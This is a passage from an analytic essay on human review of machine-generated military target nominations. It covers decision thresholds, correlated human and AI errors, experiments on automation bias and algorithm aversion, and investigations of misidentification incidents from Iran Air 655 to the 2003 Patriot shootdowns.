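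Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds against a target by how bad a false strike is relative to a missed target. Suppose a commander considers a false strike ten times as bad as a missed launcher. If the odds are 2 to 1 that the object is a launcher, the reviewer should approve only when the evidence is at least five times as likely to come from a launcher as from something else. The figure of ten is a moral and legal judgement that cannot be derived from the theory. The formula fits Sari's view that the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification.

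### A person and a program in sequence

Research on people who check a machine's alerts began with factories, flight decks and power stations. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the machine as monitoring "partially correlated noisy channels". They showed that the alarm threshold designers usually chose, which gave the best results for the machine alone, was not the best one for the pair. A better threshold also accounts for the person's workload, since every extra false alarm takes up attention.

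The person needs more than one threshold too. Meyer and Kuchar draw on a model by Robinson and Sorkin, also from 1985, in which the person's threshold depends on whether the machine has raised an alert. In the example, the program passed over 865 vehicles, including 10 launchers. If the careful reviewer applied the same standard to those vehicles as before, they would find 9 of the launchers but wrongly approve 171 other vehicles. The reviewer therefore needs much stronger evidence to approve a vehicle the program passed over than to approve one it nominated.

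Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most a person could gain from a machine that outputs only yes or no. If both have a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Reducing the machine's evidence to a label loses some of the possible gain. If the person sees the machine's full score, the same pairs could in theory reach 1.41 and 2.24, which is a reason to show reviewers more than a box around a vehicle. These figures assume that the person weighs the machine's output perfectly and has separate information.

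In the worked example, review raises the share of correct nominations from 67% to 90%, which seems much better than this, but much of the improvement comes only from being more cautious. A stricter setting on the program, with no reviewer, could have produced the same 81 correct nominations with about 18 false ones, or 82% correct. The reviewer's added effect is to cut the 18 to 9. Halving mistaken strikes is well worth a reviewer's time, but it is a much smaller effect than the full drop from 45 false nominations to 9.

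Real teams often fall short of the theoretical best. The 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied the same theory to a weapon that finds and classifies targets but needs a person's authorization. They measured the person's share in the outcome by what fraction of the uncertainty about whether the weapon attacks remains once the machine's classification is known. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, that share falls below 20%, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the final word. The share rises if the person has an independent source of information or values the two kinds of error very differently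 from the designers.

However, the measure captures influence whether or not that influence is useful. A reviewer who decided every case by coin toss would score 100%, because the coin is independent of the machine.

### When the reviewer shares the machine's errors

The odds rule is accurate only if the reviewer's false-accept rate is measured on the program's false nominations. These lorries looked enough like launchers to fool the program, and they may fool a person for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary lorries but 60% of those that fooled the program. A trial with ordinary lorries would predict that 97% of approved targets will be correct, but in use only 75% would be.

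Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint error rate is

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

When two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong about the same target 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 4.6% at a correlation of 0.4, and 6.4% at 0.6. At a correlation of 1, both are wrong 10% of the time, so the second checker catches none of the first's errors.

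Studies have found correlations of about this size. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared answers to questions about AI safety and found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, and 0.60 between those of two models. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. They estimated the correlation between underlying judgements, rather than errors, at about 0.4 for a person and a program and about 0.7 for two people. A program less accurate than a person could therefore add more to that person's judgement than a second person would, provided the gap in accuracy was not too wide.

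The people and programs in that experiment looked at the same photographs, so a reviewer can catch some of a program's mistakes without any new data. An analyst may notice that the "tubes" on a vehicle are drainpipes. But if the launcher is a good decoy, or drove away after the picture was taken, a person looking at the same image is no more likely than the program to catch the mistake. A reviewer who gets only a label and a grid reference has even less information.

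This is why the reviewers' independence matters more than their number. If a second careful reviewer with separate evidence checked the 90 nominations that the first one approved, about 73 correct and 2 false ones would remain, making the list 98% correct. If the second reviewer looked at the same picture and reached the same decisions, the list would still contain 81 correct and 9 false nominations, and adding a third and fourth reviewer who did the same would not change it.

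Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a medical example with a much lower base rate. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one alarm and 83.1% after two independent alarms. If both had read the same X-ray, the second alarm would add very little. Amin and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating such agreement as independent confirmation. An analyst would make this mistake by counting an intercepted call in the target file as support for a nomination that the program had based on the same call.

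Improving the program may not reduce the overlap between its information and the person's. In Amin and colleagues' model, this overlap stays roughly constant as the program improves, as long as the program keeps using the same pool of sources. A new sensor or informant can change the overlap.

Uncertainty about the program makes the problem harder. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied people who don't know exactly how good a machine's predictions are. If the machine's errors tend to coincide with their own, they can be sure of gaining from its predictions only if those are informative enough, and their own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' forecasting errors did tend to coincide. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap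 but did not reliably remove it. This uncertainty is severe for armies, which may never learn what was in a vehicle they destroyed.

One remedy is to have the person judge the case before seeing the machine's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets that included medical images, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. A person and a program judged each case separately, and when they disagreed, a second person decided. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the program's advice, with an overall gain of 4.45 percentage points.

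Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so that result does not settle the matter for targeting. When the program was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People who had seen the advice and disagreed with it rejected it 80% of the time. Cases that mislead a program are often hard for people too, even when people judge them separately. An army that considers a false strike much worse than a missed launcher might do better to attack only when both judgements favour it, and accept that it will miss more launchers.

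### The time a review takes

Independent evidence takes time to collect. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish them in under six hours.

Whether a review takes 20 seconds or half an hour, the records would show that a person had approved every target. But in 20 seconds a reviewer can do little more than look at the picture and read the label. Half an hour may be enough to turn another sensor on the vehicle, find out how old the image is or ask a nearby unit what it can see. These steps are the most likely to separate correct nominations from false ones, and a faster review saves labour largely by skipping them.

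A staff with only 100 hours for those 1,000 nominations could spend six minutes on each or half an hour on 200 of them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm for a similar problem. It uses completed checks to estimate where a program is least reliable and directs more human effort there. This would be a sensible way to decide which target nominations need the longest review. It would not justify attacking the others without a review, because checking a sample reveals little about any particular vehicle outside it.

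A slow review can also lose a valid target. A half-hour check on a mobile launcher may confirm it only after the vehicle has gone, which has the same effect as wrongly rejecting it. A staff short of time loses much less by delaying the check on a fixed target.

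## Experiments on people who identify targets with machine advice

The odds rule requires a reviewer's true-accept and false-accept rates, and armies rarely know either. Researchers running an experiment know the right answer to every case, so they can count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

These experiments began well before modern machine learning. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings reported tests of a simple mock-up of software for controllers who redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles to new targets. Giving the software a larger role in decisions did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the tests pointed to a risk of automation bias. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a friend-or-foe combat-identification aid, which reports "unknown" if nothing answers its radio query. They told half the participants how reliable the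 aid was, and those participants relied on it more appropriately than the rest.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes a Canadian defence programme that included related experiments. People's trust in an aid did not necessarily match its reliability, but it still affected how much they used the aid. In one experiment, the researchers displayed reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. Participants' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, rose, which more caution alone cannot achieve.

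### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more images, in which some features were partly or wholly hidden.

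After each judgement, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. The study used no actual image-recognition program.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, and did so more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. They deferred most to the human analyst among tested advisers, but more to the AI among untested ones.

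Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how likely people at each level were to change an answer on an AI's advice. The probability was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are the most overconfident about it.

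The curve measures how often people deferred to the AI, whether or not they were right to. Participants who corrected a mistake on good advice count as switching, as do those who abandoned a right answer. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the 5 practice images right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The effect of background is also small compared with everything else that affected people's choices, since the main statistical model explained only about 2% of the variation in switching.

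### West Point cadets and similar civilians

Members of the public do not approve strikes, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main comparison included only the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and not following correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

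| | West Point cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 trials (3.9%) | 143 trials (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 trials (44.4%) | 718 trials (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its figures are about twice as high as the 3.9% and 9.0% because it includes only trials in which the advice was wrong. Those percentages appear to be shares of all easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The design should have produced about 524 such trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, which is close to the numbers in the table. If the advice was wrong in half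 of the trials counted in the table, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 cases, or 7.8%, and the civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18%.

These figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could mislead only people whose first answer was right; the others already agreed with it. If participants were as accurate on these images as in practice, the cadets changed about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the civilians about 35%. These rough estimates are probably too low, because participants probably gave fewer right first answers in the real trials than in the practice rounds, which had no time limit.

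The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If half of the advice was correct, 229 rejections in about 258 cases would mean that cadets refused correct advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who knew the task well. The count probably includes participants who kept a first answer that was already correct. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The nearly equal percentages are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the machine.

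Aversion to machine advice can be as deadly as bias toward it. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air 655, an airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988 after the cruiser's crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

The finding on automation bias is better supported. The regression accounts for each person making several decisions, and its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. The cause of the difference is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task before any advice arrived, and a practice score from five images can only partly correct for that. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the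 civilians in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of the 529 the researchers contacted.

The task was also much narrower than confirming a target. Participants did not have to check how old the picture was or whether the law protected the aircraft, and in 7 to 10 seconds they had no time to point another sensor at it. The experiment also could not test the other half of automation bias, missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

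### Simulated drone strikes with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They asked people to act as the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw eight grey aerial photographs, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Each had a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

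Before the trials, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously, and a robot introduced itself as fallible. In each of the 12 trials, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random, disagreeing half the time. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not learn during the trials whether any of their answers were right.

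| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, participants also went against their first judgement in about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answers, so the loss of accuracy across all trials was only about half as large as the table suggests. The robot's advice contained no information, but it still lowered overall accuracy considerably, by roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

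Participants followed the robot selectively. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". They had also been less sure of the answers they reversed. Among the students, initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for answers they reversed and 66 for those they kept despite the robot's disagreement.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A physically present humanoid was no more persuasive than a projected one. Online, people reversed their identifications 68% of the time for a talking humanoid and 65% of the time for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Replacing a friendly, conversational interface with a plain one would therefore have prevented few of these reversals.

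Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military targeting, and they recommend tests on people with relevant experience. The task does resemble one part of targeting, which is deciding from poor evidence without ever finding out whether the decision was right.

### Whether people can check the advice

The two sets of results differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people reversed themselves when the adviser disagreed, including reversals that corrected a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report switches from right to wrong as a share of a much larger set of trials. With a count closer to Holbrook's, the civilians' 9% becomes roughly 35% and the cadets' 3.9% about 10%.

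Much of the remaining difference between the results may depend on whether people could check the advice. In the easier aircraft trials, participants had a guide to the features that mattered. In the drone task, the symbol was no longer visible, so participants could compare the robot's opinion only with their own uncertain memory. People who deferred to the advice were less confident, which supports this explanation but does not prove it, because the experiments also differed in their participants, in how the adviser behaved and in what people knew about it.

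A third experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, fits the same pattern. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 Australian officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera. The rules allowed cadets to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels. The others had boxes and labels like those of an object-recognition program, and these were sometimes wrong.

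Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they could see not to rely on the labels. With 81 people and 972 decisions, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The labels also only named objects and did not recommend shooting, so a cadet who saw "rifle" still had to judge what the stranger meant to do with it.

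An analyst with clear, live video of the suspected rocket launcher is in much the same position as these gunners, and may well overrule a wrong label. An officer who receives only the label, a grid reference and a blurred still is closer to Holbrook's participants. This officer needs the machine's help more than the analyst does, but is less able to notice when it is wrong.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

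For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of military staff, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or distrust of machines, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage.

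Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's proposals, and that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

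Lawyers and campaigners who treat automation bias as inevitable should take this result seriously, because it comes from military personnel looking at something close to a real system. But the main comparison is of willingness to approve proposals, and a lower approval rate is a mistake only if the rejected proposals were good. Similarly, explanations that raise approval are an improvement only if they raise it more for correct nominations than for false ones.

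The experimental setting also differs from targeting work. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions. A person considering a few scenarios knows that researchers will examine each answer, while a targeting officer may face a hundred nominations in a shift, with a commander waiting for the list. The participants were soldiers and officers, so their responses are better evidence than students' would be, but the experiment did not observe targeting teams at work.

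### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys of attitudes also find caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach future senior commanders. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems with randomly varied features, to find which features changed their answers. He varied nine features, covering how a force would use the technology, with what results and under what oversight, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*.

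Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the view that military personnel defer uncritically to machines.

That goes further than his method allows, because an officer can give careful answers about trust in a questionnaire and still miss a false nomination on a night shift. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) himself points out a gap between trust and approval. Officers' signatures are therefore poor evidence that they believed the machine, and sceptical survey answers don't reliably show that they would have stopped it.

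*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, has the same difficulty. Participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. Some said they agreed with its advice for their own reasons, and they may have been right, but people cannot always tell what has influenced them. Holbrook's participants probably had reasons too, and the researchers could see the robot's effect only because they had recorded each person's judgement before the robot spoke.

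### Rare errors and many options

In the aircraft and drone experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. No force would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate, but a more accurate one makes the person checking it more likely to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

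If a third of the nominations are false, a reviewer who checks 100 in a shift will see about 33 false ones. If 1% are false, the reviewer will see about one per shift on average, and none on many shifts. The reviewer may then reasonably conclude that looking closely is a waste of time, and will approve about one false nomination per shift as a result.

A more accurate program can reduce mistaken strikes even if its reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose one program produces 100 false nominations in every 1,000, and its reviewers accept 20% of the false ones. Another produces only 10, but its reviewers have relaxed and accept 60%. Twenty false nominations get through in the first case and six in the second. The second force makes fewer mistaken strikes mostly because its program is more accurate. Its commander would be wrong to assume that the reviewers could still catch the errors if a new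 kind of decoy made the program less accurate.

Software can also add to the reviewer's load by giving people more to consider. The US Air Force has tested this kind of software with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and decide how to respond to threats, in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first trial, the colonel in charge said that machine support could dramatically reduce decision time and improve the quality of decisions (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

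*Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second trial, in the summer of 2025, the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without them. A third trial followed that September. The US Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* explains that machines can explore many courses of action while people carry out only some of them, so the others remain available if the situation changes.

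These are the service's own announcements, but there is little reason to doubt that software can list options faster than people. However, a staff that used to compare three options and now receives 90 would need an hour and a half to spend one minute on each, so people will look only at the few that the software ranks highest. That may be sensible when choosing an aircraft with enough fuel. The published results concern how to respond to a threat and do not measure how often battle managers accepted a false identification, so they are no reason for confidence in target verification.

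### What seems to help

Some of the oldest evidence, from the Canadian experiments, supports telling people how reliable an aid is. But the information has to be true, and the West Point results show how easily a reassuring description can take its place. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training" as for one still in training, while it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told, but the description misled them, because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random and the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

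A program that passed its tests in a desert could mislead a targeting staff in the same way when they use it to find launchers in a forest. A measured error rate for the current terrain, season and type of target would be much more useful than a general assurance.

Explanations have a mixed record. More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. For the suspected launcher, the date of the image, a second view from another angle and the source of any intercepted signal would give the officer something to check. A sentence saying that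 the program detected "launcher-like features" would be of little help.

Another option is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the advice only when the person asks for it. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI. The remedy has limits, because their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed. A first judgement protects people much better when they have good evidence for it. It at least leaves a record, so a supervisor can see which decisions the machine changed.

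Training probably also helps, but nobody has isolated its effect on military reviewers. A proper test would randomly assign officers to different courses and measure their errors on the same targets. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends consistent designs that account for how people behave, particularly for systems that will be upgraded, since an operator may keep trusting a display whose meaning has changed.

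A force could also measure its own reviewers by adding nominations it knows are false to the daily list, then removing any the reviewers approve before passing the list on. This would give reviewers more practice at finding rare errors and give commanders an estimate of the false-accept rate, which the odds rule requires. The planted cases would have to resemble the program's real mistakes rather than ordinary lorries.

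## Investigations of misidentified targets, 1988 to 2021

Outside experiments, most of what the public knows about reviewers' errors comes from investigations of attacks that hit the wrong people.

### What the counts leave out

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24%. Official figures for earlier wars are much lower, but investigators in 1991 had better evidence. Depleted uranium in American tank shells left traces that helped show whose shells had hit a vehicle. The share is also high because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. If they had killed 1,000, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3% of the total. The count omits the allied soldiers and Iraqi civilians whom American forces killed by mistake.

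The accuracy of such a count depends on the investigations behind it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found serious flaws in the Army's inquiry into one friendly-fire death. The Army had cleared its officers without trying to resolve contradictory claims about warning shots and return fire.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, has studied US military records of civilian casualties, particularly those from Afghanistan, and found that misidentification was one of the leading causes. But the military opens a file only if somebody reports a possible civilian death, and a file may wrongly list a dead civilian as a fighter.

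Azmat Khan of The New York Times compared such files with evidence from the ground in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). She obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military gave misidentification as a cause in only 4% of cases. At the casualty sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, so 17% may be too high for the whole air campaign. The military's figure is probably too low, because its assessors rarely went to the sites or spoke to survivors.

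None of these counts includes attacks that somebody stopped. They also contain little detail about who confirmed each target and what information they relied on. Investigations of single incidents are more useful for that.

### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and was climbing normally along an established route to Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), about seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the missiles' impact. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after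 learning of a possible threat.

The misidentification began when a supervisor on the Vincennes reported that the aircraft had answered a radio query with a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a code of the kind that civilian aircraft use. Investigators found that the supervisor had left the query device aimed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Somebody then labelled the airliner an F-14 on the large display that the captain and his senior officers were watching.

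The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing the whole time. But when it was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor passing on its range and altitude began to report that it was descending and speeding up. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which the sailor, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on as fact. The adviser's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing, but the adviser did not look at it, later explaining, "I had no reason to doubt them."

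Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, though it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these memories to the moments after the missiles hit, when the wreckage fell through that height.

One officer jumped up and told the captain of the Vincennes that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On a nearby frigate, the Sides, two of the crew thought it was a civilian flight carrying pilgrims, and the frigate's captain judged that it was no threat, but this did not stop the Vincennes from attacking. The task force commander, on another ship, agreed to the attack on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link to check the cruiser's reports.

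According to the official record, Aegis had the right altitude and code for the aircraft, and the crew replaced both with what they expected. This is a narrower claim than that of Kahn and colleagues, who describe the shootdown as a crew rejecting a correct identification by a machine. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The displays made the crew's mistake easier, because the large screens could not show altitude as it changed.

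The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft that approached during a battle and ignored repeated warnings would have looked hostile anyway.

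Crowe's argument is about the captain's threshold for firing. An Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark the year before, so the captain had reason to think waiting too long could be fatal. If his threshold was as low as Crowe suggests, he might still have fired on the airliner if he had known its correct altitude, although that would have removed one of the strongest signs of an attack.

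### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, April 1994

Fogarty concluded in 1988 that looking at an aircraft was the only positive way to tell a friendly or commercial one from a hostile one. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone, mistook them for hostile aircraft and shot them down. All 26 people on board died.

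GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's investigations, describes several earlier chances to identify the helicopters. The F-15 pilots tried to identify them electronically but failed. They twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, the radar aircraft controlling flights in the area. The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks had flown into the zone but did not tell the pilots. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters' flying times only "as required", and the helicopters were on a different radio frequency.

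Each pilot then made a single pass. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the leader flew by at 450 knots (about 230 metres a second), about 1,000 feet to the side of the helicopters and 500 feet above them. The leader identified them as Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, in about the same place that a Hind carries its weapons, and neither pilot had seen a Black Hawk with these tanks before.

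The leader asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", which the leader took to mean two Hinds. The wingman said afterwards that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The AWACS crew acknowledged the leader's report by repeating the word "Hinds". Anyone listening could have thought that three parties had identified the helicopters as Hinds, when only the leader had. An officer who later examined the charges against the wingman concluded that the leader had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, in which case the answer came too late to affect the decision.

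Time pressure explains much less here than in the Vincennes case. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat to the fighters and that there was no reason to hurry. The rules required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop it, but the pilots did not report this one. The officer heard about the intercept anyway, but testified that he did not step in because he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

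Afterwards the military painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades, gave them radios that could reach the fighters and put their flight times in the daily schedule. The stripes made quick visual identification more reliable. The radios and the schedule probably helped more, because they gave the fighter pilots information they could not get by looking.

### The strike near Sayd Alim Kalay, December 2001

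On 5 December 2001 an American air controller near Sayd Alim Kalay, north of Kandahar in Afghanistan, called for a B-52 to bomb a Taliban position. The Washington Post reported the following March that the controller had just changed the battery in a satellite-navigation receiver. When it restarted, it showed its own position instead of the target's, and the controller sent those coordinates to the bomber. The 2,000-pound bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies. Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's leader, was slightly hurt.

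The controller knew what the target was and had good reason to think it lawful. The failure was that the coordinates no longer referred to the target the controller had assessed. The bomber's crew could not notice this because they had no separate view of the target.

Software could catch this mistake more easily than any other in these investigations. A program that compared the target's coordinates with the team's own position would have shown that they were the same. A receiver with separate displays for the two would also have helped.

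### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

The most complete public account of how the batteries worked comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot was deployed in the invasion to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radars. The system classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a radar-homing missile. The firing procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design because people could not keep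 up with the attacks.

Iraq fired few missiles, however. The batteries engaged nine, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about one per 20,000 flights, but because there were so few missiles, they made up 18% of the 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. To lower it to 1% with the same number of missiles, the batteries would have had to make only one mistake in about 450,000 flights. The base rate matters here as it did for the rocket launchers, and a system tested mainly against missiles could seem very accurate before anyone used it among many friendly aircraft.

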